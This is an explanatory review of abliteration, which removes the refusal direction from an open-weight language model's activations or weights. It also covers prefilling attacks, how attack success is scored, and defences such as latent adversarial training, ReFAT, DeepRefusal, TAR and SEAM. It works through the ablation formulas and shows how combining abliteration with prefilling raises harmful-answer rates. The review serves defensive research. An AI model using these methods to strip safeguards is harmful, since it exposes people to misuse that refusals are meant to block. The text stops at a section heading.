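# Training open-weight language models to keep refusing after their refusal direction is removed

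## What is abliteration, and why is it hard to stop in open-weight models?

Abliteration is an edit that makes a language model stop refusing harmful requests. Someone finds a direction in the model's internal activations that is associated with refusal, and removes it. This takes little computing power and no further training, and the model keeps most of its other abilities. Because the edit requires access to the model's internals, it matters most for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, run and change. Researchers have responded by trying to train models, before release, to keep refusing after someone removes the direction.

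A company that runs a model on its own servers has protections besides the model's refusals. It can filter inputs and outputs, monitor for misuse, close accounts or withdraw the model. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, explain why these protections do not carry over to a model that anyone can download. Users can switch off any filter that ships with the weights, nobody monitors what they do on their own machines, and nobody can recall the copies. When outside evaluators found that the April 2025 update of GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, OpenAI restored the previous version. Casper and colleagues contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than three million downloads a month, which OpenAI cannot roll back in the same way. Any remaining protection has to be in the weights,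 which users can change.

### Refusal and the residual stream

A language model is first trained to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, and at that stage it has no habit of refusing. Developers add the habit through safety tuning, in which they train the model on examples of refusals or reward it for answers that people prefer. The resulting refusals are very uniform. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) reports that Llama-2-7B-Chat, a chat model from Meta, began 96.1% of its replies to 330 harmful instructions with "I cannot" or "I apologize".

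To see where such a refusal comes from, one has to look at how a transformer, the standard design for these models, passes information along. For every token it keeps a long list of numbers, a vector, which each layer reads from and adds to. This running vector is the residual stream. A layer has two parts that write to it, an attention part that brings in information from earlier tokens and a feed-forward part that works on each token separately:

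new vector = old vector + attention output + feed-forward output

At any point in the model, the vector is the sum of everything the earlier parts have added. Its values at that point are the model's activations. Many researchers suspect that models represent concepts as directions in this vector space, and that the length of the vector's component along a concept's direction is how much of that concept is present.

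Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, tested this idea on refusal in 13 chat models from five families, with 1.8 billion to 72 billion parameters. In each model, they found one direction whose removal from the residual stream largely stopped the model from refusing harmful requests. Adding the direction made the model refuse harmless requests. For example, Google's Gemma 7B declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. The second test matters because many kinds of damage might stop a model from refusing, but far fewer would make it refuse harmless requests.

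Removing the refusal direction from Llama-3 8B Instruct cut its refusal score, the share of replies that contain a stock refusal phrase, from 0.95 to 0.01. The share of replies that a separate safety classifier rated safe fell from 0.97 to 0.15. General ability barely changed. The model's loss on a sample of ordinary web text, which measures how badly it predicts the next token, rose from 2.348 to 2.362, and its score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, fell from 65.8 to 65.0. The only consistent drop was on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, where all 13 models did worse.

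These figures are for models from 2024 and earlier. Arditi and colleagues called their work an existence proof, a weaker claim than others have sometimes attributed to them. They did not search for the best way to find the direction, and they left open whether it represents refusal, harm or danger. Later studies have found more than one direction that affects refusal.

Steady test scores also don't mean that nothing else changed. *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (Fafuła, 2026) compared two newer models with their abliterated versions on 21,600 forecasts of whether a Polish share would rise or fall, a task none of the models refused. The abliterated versions predicted a rise more often, by 12.2 percentage points in one family and 7.4 in the other. The paper is a draft by an independent researcher and covers one narrow task, but its design is careful, with identical prompts for both versions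 of each model. The result is evidence against the idea that abliteration removes only refusal.

### How the removal works

Researchers usually estimate the refusal direction as a difference in means. They run the model on a set of harmful prompts and a set of harmless ones, average the activations within each set, and subtract the harmless average from the harmful average. Averaging removes most of the variation between prompts, such as topic and phrasing, and leaves what separates the two sets. Dividing the difference by its length gives a vector r of length 1, which keeps only the direction.

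A real residual stream has thousands of dimensions, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose the activations average (4, 5) on harmful prompts and (1, 1) on harmless ones. The difference is (3, 4), and dividing it by its length, 5, gives r = (0.6, 0.8).

Directional ablation subtracts from an activation h its component along r:

h' = h - (h·r)r

Here h·r is the dot product, the sum of the products of the vectors' matching entries. If h = (5, 0), then h·r = 5 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.8 = 3, and (h·r)r = (1.8, 2.4). Subtracting this from h gives h' = (3.2, -2.4). The dot product of h' and r is 3.2 × 0.6 - 2.4 × 0.8 = 0, so nothing is left along r. The part of h at right angles to r does not change. In a space of thousands of dimensions, the operation removes only one, which helps explain why the model still works.

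Done this way, someone has to intervene every time the model runs. Arditi and colleagues showed that the same projection can go into the weights once and stay there. A layer writes to the residual stream by multiplying some internal vector t by a matrix W and adding the product Wt. Instead of correcting each product, one can correct the matrix:

W' = W - r(rᵀW)

The term rᵀW gives the component of W's output along r, and the formula subtracts that component. A layer that used to write (5, 0) now writes (3.2, -2.4). The residual stream is the sum of these outputs, so if none of them has a component along r, neither does the sum. Once every matrix that writes to the residual stream has been edited this way, the model computes the same thing as the original model under constant ablation. The edited model is also an ordinary model file, so its maker can share it with people who know nothing about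 refusal directions.

Abliteration takes only some averages and a matrix multiplication. It doesn't use gradients, which networks use to correct their errors step by step as they learn. It also requires less data than a fine-tuning attack, in which someone trains a released model further on harmful examples to undo its safety tuning. To fine-tune Llama-3 8B for comparison, Arditi and colleagues first had to assemble 243 harmful requests with a harmful answer to each. Abliteration needs only the requests, because it uses the model's activations while it reads the prompt, before it answers. Arditi and colleagues put the computing cost of abliterating a 70-billion-parameter model at under $5.

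Abliteration doesn't teach the model anything new. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, 2026) points out that a model already has a good deal of harmful knowledge from its original training text, and that refusal only keeps the model from sharing it.

### Prefilling, and why the two attacks combine

Prefilling is an even simpler way to get past a refusal, and it doesn't change the model's weights. A language model writes one token at a time, and each new token depends on all the text so far, including the model's own words. Someone running the model can therefore write the first words of its answer, such as a cheerful agreement to help, and let the model continue from there.

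It works because safety tuning acts mostly on the opening of an answer. Qi and colleagues took harmful answers and compared the probabilities that tuned and untuned models gave to each token. These differed sharply over the first few tokens and much less after that. Supplying the opening words of a refusal also made an untuned model much safer. An untuned Llama-2 7B gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the test instructions, but to only 2.1% when the researchers started its answer with "I apologize, but I cannot".

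The tuned models had a matching weakness. As Qi and colleagues prefilled more tokens of a harmful answer, the attack success rate (ASR) rose quickly from near zero to over 50%. ASR is the share of harmful prompts that the attacked model answers harmfully, as classified by a judge model. A prefilling experiment in *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2025) led to the same conclusion.

Qi and colleagues trace the weakness to the training data. People who write example answers do not normally begin a harmful answer and then refuse halfway through. Reinforcement learning does not fix this, because a model that has learned to open with a refusal almost never produces a harmful opening, so it is almost never penalized for continuing one. Training on answers that start harmfully and then turn into refusals helps somewhat. In *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025), models trained this way refused only about 40% of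 the time once the prefilled harmful text reached 500 tokens.

An attacker can use abliteration and prefilling on the same model because they interfere with different things. Abliteration changes the model's computation at every position in the text, while prefilling supplies the opening words of its answer. Any refusal that survives abliteration will probably show in those opening words, which the attacker has already written. If a model tends to start refusing partway through a prefilled answer, it presumably does so with the same internal machinery that abliteration has weakened.

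Kuo and colleagues tried combining abliteration with prefilling on ordinary safety-tuned Llama models, using harmful prompts from BeaverTails. On the 3-billion-parameter model, ASR was 16% with no attack, 37% with prefilling, 59% with abliteration and 89% with both. On the 8-billion-parameter model, abliteration alone already reached 85%, and adding prefilling raised it only to 86%. They used the same one-sentence prefill for every prompt, and a better one might well raise ASR further. On some models with extra safeguards, however, the combined attack did worse than abliteration alone.

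### What the defender and the attacker can do

Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *INSEP*, describe a threat model for abliteration, which states what the defender and the attacker each know and may do. The defender acts once, by training the model before release, and never sees the prompts the attacker will use. The attacker then has the weights, a set of harmful and harmless prompts, and unlimited computing time offline. The attacker uses these to estimate a new refusal direction, and decides where in the model to remove it, how strongly, and whether to remove other directions too.

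Abliteration is hard to stop in large part because the defender has to commit to a method first, and the attacker can then take as long as they like to study it. The attacker loses only time on failed attempts, and nobody else learns of them. If someone finds a weakness after release, the developer can publish a better model, but the old one stays in circulation. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) concludes that every step before release matters more because release is irreversible. As a reason for urgency, it cites an estimate by the research institute Epoch AI that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by only six months to a year.

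Brugere and colleagues exclude fine-tuning attacks from their threat model because they treat them as a separate problem with its own defences. That is a fair way to isolate one question, but a real attacker can still use them. Casper and colleagues doubt that any safeguard can survive enough fine-tuning on enough data, and think the realistic aim is to make tampering require a lot of effort. A claim that a defence "holds" therefore means little until readers know which attacks the testers tried and how much effort they put into each.

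Some newer open-weight models are harder to strip of refusal within a fixed budget, but developers cannot count on improvements in ordinary safety tuning to have this effect. Young (2026), in *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?*, removed refusal from an older and a newer release in each of five pairs of open-weight models, then counted the remaining refusals on 972 harmful prompts. After attacks that removed refusal directions, the newer releases' refusal rates ranged from 1 point lower to 37 points higher than those of the older ones. The difference depended on the pair, the method and how much searching the attacker did.

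### Counting a successful attack

ASR depends on what counts as a harmful answer. The easiest test is to search for stock refusal phrases, but Arditi and colleagues give examples of it making errors in both directions. Asked for a tutorial on making a bomb, an abliterated Gemma 7B suggested mixing baking soda, citric acid and Epsom salt. The reply was harmless, but the test would count it as a successful attack because it contained no refusal phrase. An abliterated version of Alibaba's Qwen 72B said it could not help and then outlined how to break into a laboratory, which the test would count as a refusal.

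For this reason, most studies now use a judge model, a second language model that reads the request and reply and decides whether the reply is harmful. Judges also make mistakes. Young cites a comparison with human labels that used Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Phrase matching scored 0.37, the judge WildGuard 0.61, and judges fine-tuned for the task about 0.81. Nobody has yet checked WildGuard, the judge Young used, against human labels on replies from edited models.

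A low ASR can also be misleading. Brugere and colleagues point out that a judge will rate gibberish, evasion and off-topic chatter as safe, so a defence that leaves the model unable to answer anything gets an excellent score. ASR depends on the test conditions too. After abliteration, Llama-2 7B had an ASR of 22.6% with its default system prompt, a standing instruction to be safe, and 79.9% without it. An attacker can leave the system prompt out, so the higher figure is the relevant one for open weights.

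ASR also depends on the number of attempts. Kuo and colleagues use best-of-N scoring, which counts a prompt as broken if any of N attempts on it succeeds. Each attempt uses a different abliteration configuration, varying where and how strongly the refusal direction is removed. If one configuration breaks the first five of ten prompts and another breaks the last five, each has an ASR of 50%, but best-of-2 scoring gives 100%. This scoring fits an attacker who can run every configuration offline and keep whichever answer is useful. It also inflates the ASR of weak attacks, since 96 independent tries with a 4% chance each would break about 98% of prompts.

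Kuo and colleagues attacked a Llama model protected by SEAM, a safeguard against fine-tuning attacks, using harmful requests from a collection called AdvBench. One configuration picked at random succeeded on 4% of the prompts, and the full set of 96 succeeded on 96%. But a single configuration that they had selected on separate prompts succeeded on 84%, so most of the success came from finding a good configuration rather than from the number of tries. Selection worked less well on another collection, HarmBench, where the top choice succeeded on 8% and the top five together on 90%. Brugere and colleagues instead score each defence against one configuration, the strongest that still produces coherent text. This score can never exceed a best-of-N score over the same configurations, prompts and judge.

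## How can a model be trained to refuse while its refusal direction is switched off?

Ordinary safety tuning teaches a model to refuse only while its internals are intact. In the simplest version, developers take a harmful prompt and a refusal, and adjust the weights to reduce

loss = -log P(refusal | harmful prompt)

Here P is the probability that the model assigns to that refusal. The loss is 0 when P is 1 and grows as P falls. A model whose refusals all depend on one direction can reach as low a loss as a model with several independent ways to reach a refusal, so training on this loss does not favor the second, more robust model.

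One remedy is to add a second loss, which developers compute while they ablate the refusal direction:

loss = -log P(refusal | harmful prompt, direction ablated)

A larger activation along the ablated direction doesn't reduce this loss, so the model has to learn to refuse using the rest of its activations. Developers ablate the direction only during training and release the model with it in place.

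This is a form of adversarial training, in which developers attack a model as they train it and teach it to behave well anyway. They have to decide which attack to use.

### Searching for harmful perturbations

In latent adversarial training (LAT), the attack is a change to the model's activations. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, pair each harmful prompt with a refusal and a harmful answer. At each training step they first hold the weights fixed and search for a perturbation δ, a vector to add to the residual stream, that makes the harmful answer more likely. Then they hold δ fixed and update the weights so that the model refuses in spite of it:

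attack: choose δ to reduce loss(harmful answer | activations + δ), with the length of δ at most ε

defence: choose weights to reduce loss(refusal | activations + δ)

The limit ε keeps the search from simply wrecking the activations. This version of LAT is "targeted" because the search aims at a particular harmful answer. Earlier, untargeted versions only pushed the model away from the answer developers wanted.

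Sheshadri and colleagues perturbed four layers, only at the prompt positions. They also perturbed the embeddings, the vectors that enter the first layer. On Llama-3 8B, the combination cut ASR under prefilling from 48.8% to 6.8%, while refusal training alone cut it to 13.5%. All six of their attacks worked through text, so none tested ablation.

LAT does much worse against ablation. Abbas, Petrova and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*, trained Llama-2 7B with untargeted LAT at a single layer, then removed the trained model's own refusal direction. The model refused 16.9% of 520 harmful prompts, compared with 20.4% for the original chat model after the same attack. The confidence intervals overlap, so LAT may not have reduced refusal, but there is no sign that it helped. A model trained with perturbed embeddings instead of LAT refused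 38.1%.

Abbas and colleagues found that LAT concentrated refusal in fewer directions, although they had expected it to spread refusal over more. When they broke down the differences between activations on harmful and harmless prompts, two directions accounted for about 74% of the variance in the LAT model and about 54% in the original. A single estimated direction therefore captures more of what separates the prompts, which may be why removing it works so well. Their experiment covers one model and one kind of LAT. For targeted LAT on Llama-3 8B, *Beyond Surface Alignment* reports an ASR of 0% under prefilling but 91.0% under ablation, barely below the original model's 92.5%.

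LAT also takes a lot of compute. Each step of the search requires a forward pass, which runs the model, and a backward pass, which calculates gradients. One weight update takes about 11 of each, compared with one of each in ordinary fine-tuning.

### Why ablation can replace the search

Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024), in *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training*, propose using ablation of the refusal direction as the attack, instead of searching for one. Their method, ReFAT, is based on the idea that many different jailbreaks already work by suppressing this direction.

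To test this, Yu and colleagues ran four prompt attacks on Llama-3 8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma 7B. GCG uses gradients to find a string of tokens to append to a request. PAIR uses a second language model to rewrite the request repeatedly until the target model complies. AutoDAN evolves prompts with a genetic algorithm, and the fourth attack used a set of human-written templates. For each attack, they compared the activations on a harmful request with those on the version that succeeded. The average shift pointed away from the refusal direction much more than it would by chance.

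The suppression could be a side effect of the jailbreaks, so they gave the models the successful jailbreak prompts while resetting the component along the refusal direction to its average on the original harmful requests. The attacks then largely stopped working, and the models did about as well as before on general tests. This is good evidence that suppressing the direction is part of how the jailbreaks work.

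The next step in the argument, that the refusal direction is close to the worst possible perturbation, is weaker. Adversarial training is supposed to use such a perturbation, so Yu and colleagues compared the refusal direction with 99 random directions of the same length, ranking them by how far each moved the model from refusing towards complying. Refusal directions taken from the last few layers ranked near the most damaging. But in a space of thousands of dimensions, nearly all random directions have little to do with refusal, so outranking 99 of them is weak evidence. A comparison with perturbations found by gradient search would have been more informative. The missing comparison matters less for a defence against abliteration, because ablation is the attack that developers want to stop.

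### ReFAT

Yu and colleagues train on 5,000 harmful requests with refusals and 5,000 harmless ones with helpful answers. They add 150 examples from XSTest, a collection of harmless requests that look dangerous. Training goes as follows:

1. Every four steps, they run the current model on 32 harmful and 32 harmless training prompts and calculate the difference in means at the last token of the prompt. They do this separately for each layer. The estimate needs refreshing because the activations change as the weights do.
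2. With a probability of 0.5, they ablate these directions while the model processes the harmful prompts in the batch. They do so in roughly the last three quarters of the layers, which in Llama-3 8B means layers 8 to 32.
3. They calculate the loss on the refusals, with or without ablation according to the draw.
4. They calculate the loss on the helpful answers to harmless prompts, always with the model intact, then add the two losses and update the weights.

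Averaged over the random draws, the loss is

L = -p log P(refusal | harmful prompt, ablated) - (1 - p) log P(refusal | harmful prompt) - log P(helpful answer | harmless prompt)

with p = 0.5. The middle term keeps the model refusing in its normal state. Without the last term, the model could satisfy the other two by refusing everything. Yu and colleagues also tried values of p from 0.25 to 1 and found that 0.5 gave the best balance between harmful requests with and without an attack. Training for more than one pass over the data tended to raise ASR again.

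They then tested the models on 400 harmful requests and averaged the verdicts of three judge models. Under ablation, ASR (%) was:

| Training | Llama-3 8B | Mistral-7B | Gemma 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 53.3 | 85.6 | 92.8 |
| Refusal training without ablation | 50.8 | 70.0 | 44.2 |
| Perturbed embeddings | 36.5 | 67.2 | 64.4 |
| Targeted LAT | 45.0 | not tested | not tested |
| ReFAT | 10.4 | 21.1 | 18.8 |

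Later papers usually cite the fall from 53% to 10% on Llama-3 8B. The second row is the most useful comparison, because those models were trained on the same refusals without ablation. On Llama-3 8B, the extra refusals did almost nothing, so ablation during training must account for nearly all of the improvement. The ReFAT version of that model also had an ASR of 7.6% with no attack, so ablating its refusal direction added less than 3 points.

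ReFAT also helped against most of the prompt attacks. On Llama-3 8B, ASR fell from 29.9% to 11.5% under PAIR and from 27.1% to 13.3% under GCG, although LAT did better on GCG, at 9.1%. MMLU fell from 65.9 to 65.2, and the model answered about as many of the XSTest requests as before. ReFAT uses an average of 1.5 forward passes and one backward pass per update, roughly a ninth of what LAT uses.

With the refusal direction ablated, the original Llama-3 8B typically began with a friendly opening and then gave a harmful answer. The ablated ReFAT version often kept the friendly opening but then declined. This might suggest some resistance to prefilling, but Yu and colleagues did not test that attack, and an opening the model writes itself differs from one an attacker supplies.

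Yu and colleagues found that some prompts still bypassed the model's refusals. Some GCG suffixes led the model to answer in Italian or colloquial English, where it was less likely to refuse. They suggest estimating the refusal direction from a wider range of languages and styles, since they estimated theirs from fairly uniform English instructions.

Their ablation test also differs slightly from the ablation in the training loss. The test sets the component along the refusal direction to its average on harmless prompts, while training sets it to zero to save time. In the two-dimensional example from the previous section, the test would move the average harmful activation from (4, 5) to the harmless average, (1, 1). The difference matters for Llama-3 8B because its activations on harmless prompts are not centred on zero along the direction, and zeroing the component sometimes damages the model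 without stopping it from refusing.

The paper does not specify whether the ablation test used the refusal direction from the original model or the trained one. An attacker with the weights can estimate the direction again after training, so a test with the old direction would be too easy to pass. There is no official code to check. Coalson and Hong (2026), in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, left ReFAT out of their comparison because they could not reliably reproduce its results.

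### Training on harmful openings

Prefilling calls for a different kind of training, which Qi and colleagues introduced. Their starting point is that the probability of a harmful answer is a product:

P(harmful answer) = P(first token) × P(rest of the answer | first token)

Safety tuning can bring the product close to zero by reducing only P(first token). Prefilling supplies that token, so the model's protection then depends only on the second factor.

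To reduce the second factor, Qi and colleagues built training examples from a harmful request, a harmful answer and a refusal. They keep the first k tokens of the harmful answer and train the model to write the refusal straight after them, even in the middle of a sentence. In one example, "I cannot fulfill your request" comes right after the first step of a set of dangerous instructions. Half the time k is 0, which gives an ordinary refusal example, and otherwise it is a random number from 1 to 100. The loss is

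L = 0.2 × [-log P(refusal | harmful prompt, first k tokens of harmful answer)] + 0.8 × [-log P(original answer | harmless prompt)]

The "original answer" is what the model wrote before this training, so the second part holds its ordinary behaviour steady.

With only 256 harmful examples, the training cut Llama-2-7B-Chat's ASR from 42.1% to 2.8% with five prefilled tokens and from 57.0% to 4.5% with 40. Under GCG, which tries to make the model open with agreement, ASR fell from 36.5% to 18.4%. The model's win rate against an older OpenAI model on general answers slipped from 51.8% to 49.5%. However, the longest prefill in this test was well within the 100 tokens used in training. *Any-Depth Alignment* reports a much weaker result at 500 tokens, which suggests that the protection does not extend far beyond the prefill lengths used in training.

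Training can also deepen refusal without examples of this kind. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compares standard preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers, with a staged version. From the 20th to the 100th token of unsafe answers, the staged version suppressed the unsafe text 2.7 times as strongly on average across three models. The paper attributes the models' better resistance to prefilling to this stronger suppression, which is plausible, but the measurement shows only that the two occurred together.

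### DeepRefusal

In *Beyond Surface Alignment*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues introduced DeepRefusal, which combines training on harmful openings with ablation of the refusal direction. They estimate this direction once, before training, by calculating a difference in means at every layer and at several token positions. They keep the one direction that best causes refusals when added and best prevents them when ablated, then use it at every layer without updating it.

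During training they ablate it in random places. For each layer, they draw at random, with probability p, whether to ablate there at all. Within a chosen layer, they make another draw with probability p for each token:

h' = h - Q × M × (h·r)r

Q is 1 if they have chosen the layer and 0 otherwise, and M is the equivalent variable for the token. They ablate only when both are 1, so the chance of ablating a given token at a given layer is p², or a quarter at their preferred value of p = 0.5. They make separate draws for the attention output, the feed-forward output and the residual stream.

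Llama-3 8B has 32 layers, so almost every token loses the direction at some layer. Later layers can write it back, after which it may or may not be removed again. The model therefore has to refuse from many partly ablated states. ReFAT instead removes the direction from a whole block of layers at once.

The harmful examples begin with 20 to 25 tokens of a harmful answer, and the model must then refuse. The loss gives harmful examples a weight of 0.2 and harmless ones a weight of 0.8, as Qi and colleagues do. Unlike ReFAT, DeepRefusal also applies the random ablation to the harmless examples, so the model learns to be helpful without the refusal direction too. The training set has 2,000 harmful examples, 4,000 harmless ones and 500 harmless ones that look dangerous. One pass takes about 45 minutes on a single A100, a data-centre graphics processor.

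Xie and colleagues tested ablation in two ways. In one, they estimated a new refusal direction on the trained model, as an attacker with the weights would. In the other, they transferred the direction from the original model. ASR (%) before and after DeepRefusal was:

| Model | New direction | Transferred direction | Prefilling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 92.5 → 0.2 | 92.5 → 0.4 | 86.8 → 0.4 |
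| Llama-2 7B | 90.4 → 36.9 | 90.4 → 0.0 | 30.1 → 0.0 |
| Gemma 7B | 78.9 → 0.0 | 78.9 → 1.3 | 17.5 → 0.0 |
| Mistral-7B | not reported | 94.8 → 0.0 | 95.8 → 0.2 |

For Mistral-7B, which refuses little to begin with, the transferred direction came from a version with extra refusal training.

Llama-2 7B is the most important exception for open-weight models. After training, it fully resisted removal of the original refusal direction, but removing a newly estimated direction still stopped it from refusing on more than a third of the prompts. Much of its new way of refusing apparently lay along another direction that the same method could find. Testing with only the original direction would have missed this.

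A thorough test needs both a newly estimated direction and a transferred one, because the new estimate is not always the stronger attack. Xie and colleagues also tested Circuit Breakers, a defence that steers harmful internal states towards nonsense. On Llama-3 8B with this defence, ASR was 1.2% when the attack used a newly estimated direction and 48.0% when it used the transferred one.

The paper claims that DeepRefusal reduces ASR by about 95% across four models and six attacks. This is a relative reduction, and the paper does not explain how it was averaged. A plain average of the ASRs in its main table falls from about 63% to 6%, a relative reduction of 91%. The results also vary widely. On Mistral-7B, an attack that disguises requests as programming tasks still succeeded 73.5% of the time, down from 86.5%.

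Llama-3 8B kept nearly all of its general knowledge, with its MMLU score going from 63.8 to 63.6. Its score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 75.4 to 72.4. The drop was proportionally larger on MT-Bench, in which a judge model rates conversations out of 10, from 6.9 to 5.9. Refusal training on the same data without ablation lowered that score to 6.3, so ablation caused only part of the drop.

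### Which parts of DeepRefusal matter?

Xie and colleagues retrained Llama-3 8B with different values of p. The last column gives over-refusal, the share of 200 harmless requests that the model refused. All figures are percentages:

| p | ASR, new direction | ASR, transferred direction | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 77.7 | 76.6 | 20.0 |
| 0.1 | 79.7 | 56.6 | 22.0 |
| 0.3 | 73.5 | 11.1 | 23.5 |
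| 0.5 | 3.3 | 0.4 | 28.5 |
| 0.7 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 40.5 |
| 1 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 49.5 |

Light ablation teaches the model to refuse without the original direction but leaves it vulnerable to a newly estimated one. At p = 0.3, attacks using the transferred direction succeed on 11.1% of prompts, while those using the new direction succeed on 73.5%. Protection against the new direction appears abruptly between p = 0.3 and p = 0.5, as the share of ablated positions rises from 9% to 25%. Beyond that, ASR can fall little further, and over-refusal rises to almost half of the harmless requests. The range of good values is therefore narrow, and these tests cover only one model. The paper doesn't explain why the 3.3% at p = 0.5 differs from the 0.2% in the main results.

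Neither kind of training can replace the other. When Xie and colleagues trained Llama-3 8B with harmful openings but no ablation, its ASR was 3.0% under prefilling and 77.7% under ablation. When they trained it with ablation but no harmful openings, its ASR was 83.7% under prefilling and 0.0% under ablation. Training a model to refuse without its usual direction therefore does not automatically train it to refuse partway through an answer. DeepRefusal trains both skills together, but the paper tests the two attacks only separately.

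Two other tests are hard to reconcile with ReFAT. ASR under ablation rose from 0.2% to 77.4% when Xie and colleagues gave each layer its own direction, and to 75.8% when they recomputed the direction during training. ReFAT does both and reports good results. Xie and colleagues say their recomputed directions were unstable and often failed to control refusal, in which case the model would have been trained against the wrong attack.

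These tests suggest that the quality of the estimated direction matters a great deal, and that a choice that works in one training scheme may not work in another. They don't show that ReFAT fails, because they changed one part of DeepRefusal and left its random ablation in place. Recomputing the direction also raised ASR under prefilling from 0.4% to 76.2%, even though the model should still have been training on harmful openings, so something more general may have gone wrong in that run.

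### Training against one direction

ReFAT and DeepRefusal both train a model to refuse with one estimated direction removed. ReFAT updates its estimate during training but removes only the latest one, so the model could in principle fall back on a direction it used earlier. DeepRefusal keeps removing the original direction, even if the model has since come to rely on a different one to refuse. Coalson and Hong describe both methods as hardening the existing refusal mechanism, and propose removing every direction found so far before training the model to refuse again.

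The protection can extend beyond the direction used in training. Xie and colleagues attacked the DeepRefusal version of Llama-3 8B using directions estimated by three other methods, two of which look for several separate directions that each affect refusal. These attacks succeeded on 47% to 91% of prompts with the original model, but on no more than 1.3% with the trained one. The loss does not require this broader protection, because it is satisfied as soon as the model can refuse without the chosen direction, whether the replacement is spread across many directions or lies along a single new one. In Llama-2 7B, much of the replacement seems to lie along a single new direction.

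## Do safeguards against harmful fine-tuning also stop abliteration?

ReFAT and DeepRefusal train a model directly against ablation. Many other safeguards for open-weight models defend against fine-tuning attacks, which can also be very cheap. Wang, Zhu and Wang (2025), in *Self-Destructive Language Models*, cite a case in which ten harmful examples and less than $0.20 were enough to undo the safety tuning of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. Kuo and colleagues tested whether two of these safeguards, TAR and SEAM, also stop abliteration. Abliteration still worked very well on SEAM. The results for TAR are mixed, and some of the published figures contradict each other.

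### TAR: practising against simulated fine-tuning

Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, introduced TAR, short for tampering attack resistance. Like ReFAT, it is a form of adversarial training, but the simulated attack is a short run of harmful fine-tuning. They start with a model that already refuses, and then repeat these steps:

1. They copy the model and fine-tune the copy on harmful data, for 64 steps in their refusal experiments. This is the inner loop.
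2. They test whether the attacked copy still prefers refusals to harmful answers, using direct preference optimization (DPO), a loss that falls as the model's preference for the better of two answers grows.
3. They calculate which change to the copy's weights would reduce this loss, and make that change to the original model.
4. In the same update, they also train the original model on harmless text, so that it keeps its general abilities.

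The whole loss is

L = λ₁ × (preference loss of the attacked copy) + λ₂ × [-log P(harmless text) + ‖h - h₀‖²]

Here h denotes the residual stream activations on harmless text and h₀ the same activations before TAR training, so the last term penalizes changes to these activations. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ balance the two goals.

In step 3, Tamirisa and colleagues simplify the calculation by assuming that if they changed the original weights, the attack's shift to each weight would stay the same. An exact calculation would have to trace how each original weight affected all 64 steps of the attack. For example, suppose the attack moves one weight from 2.0 to 2.3, and the attacked copy would refuse more often if that weight were 2.2. They would lower the original weight to 1.9, assuming the attack would then move it to 2.2.

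TAR also has a version that hides hazardous knowledge, and most of its reputation comes from that version. Across up to 26 different fine-tuning attacks, a protected Llama-3 8B correctly answered an average of 35.2% of multiple-choice questions related to biosecurity, compared with 70.5% for the unprotected model and 25% for guessing. The refusal version gave much less protection. Across five fine-tuning attacks, its average ASR was 63.9%, compared with 72.5% for the ordinary chat model, and its MT-Bench score for conversation was 6.3 instead of 8.1. Kuo and colleagues tested the refusal version, which had shown only a modest benefit against fine-tuning, the attack TAR simulates.

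Tamirisa and colleagues define tampering as any attack that directly modifies the weights. Abliteration fits that definition, but they simulated and tested only fine-tuning. They excluded jailbreaks that work through the input, and suggested defending against both these and tampering as future work.

### SEAM: making harmful training backfire

Wang and colleagues designed SEAM to make a model fall apart when someone fine-tunes it on harmful data. The method relies on two gradients. One, gₐ, comes from the loss on harmful answers, and the other, g_b, from the loss on helpful answers to harmless prompts. A gradient points in the direction in which a loss rises fastest, so fine-tuning moves the weights a small step the opposite way. If an attacker takes a step of size η to reduce the loss on harmful answers, the loss on harmless ones changes by approximately

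change in harmless loss ≈ -η (gₐ·g_b)

When the gradients are at right angles, their dot product is zero and the model's general abilities barely change. When they oppose each other, the dot product is negative, so a step that makes the model better at harmful answers also raises the harmless loss and weakens its general abilities. For example, in a model with two weights, if gₐ = (3, 4) and g_b = (-3, -4), the dot product is -25, and a step of size 0.01 raises the harmless loss by about 0.25.

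To bring this about, Wang and colleagues train the model on

L = -log(loss on harmful answers) + α × (loss on refusals) + β × cos(gₐ, g_b)

The cosine is 1 when the gradients point the same way and -1 when they are opposite, so reducing it pushes them toward opposite directions. The first term makes harmful answers less likely before release. An attacker then needs more training steps to restore them, which gives the damage more time to build up. The logarithm weakens this term's effect as the loss on harmful answers grows, so that it doesn't ruin the model before release. The refusal term keeps the model stable and teaches it to refuse harmful prompts.

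Training on the cosine requires knowing how the gradients change with the weights. For a model with billions of weights, that means a table of second derivatives with billions of rows and columns. Wang and colleagues avoid the table by shifting the weights slightly, calculating the gradients again and using the difference as an estimate.

SEAM's trap works well against harmful fine-tuning, the attack it was built for. In one experiment, Wang and colleagues protected Llama-2 7B using seven categories of harmful content and attacked it with examples from the remaining categories. Under the most aggressive fine-tuning, the unprotected model scored 77.5 out of 100 for harmfulness, as rated by a classifier, and still averaged 48.9% on general tests. The SEAM model scored 0 for harmfulness and averaged 26.6% on the general tests, which left the attacker with a useless model. Before any attack,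 SEAM had lowered the model's MMLU score by less than one point.

But the damage depends on the attacker following gₐ. Abliteration involves no gradient steps, so there is no reason to expect it to cause that damage. Any protection SEAM gives against abliteration would have to come from the other two terms of the loss.

### What happened under abliteration and prefilling

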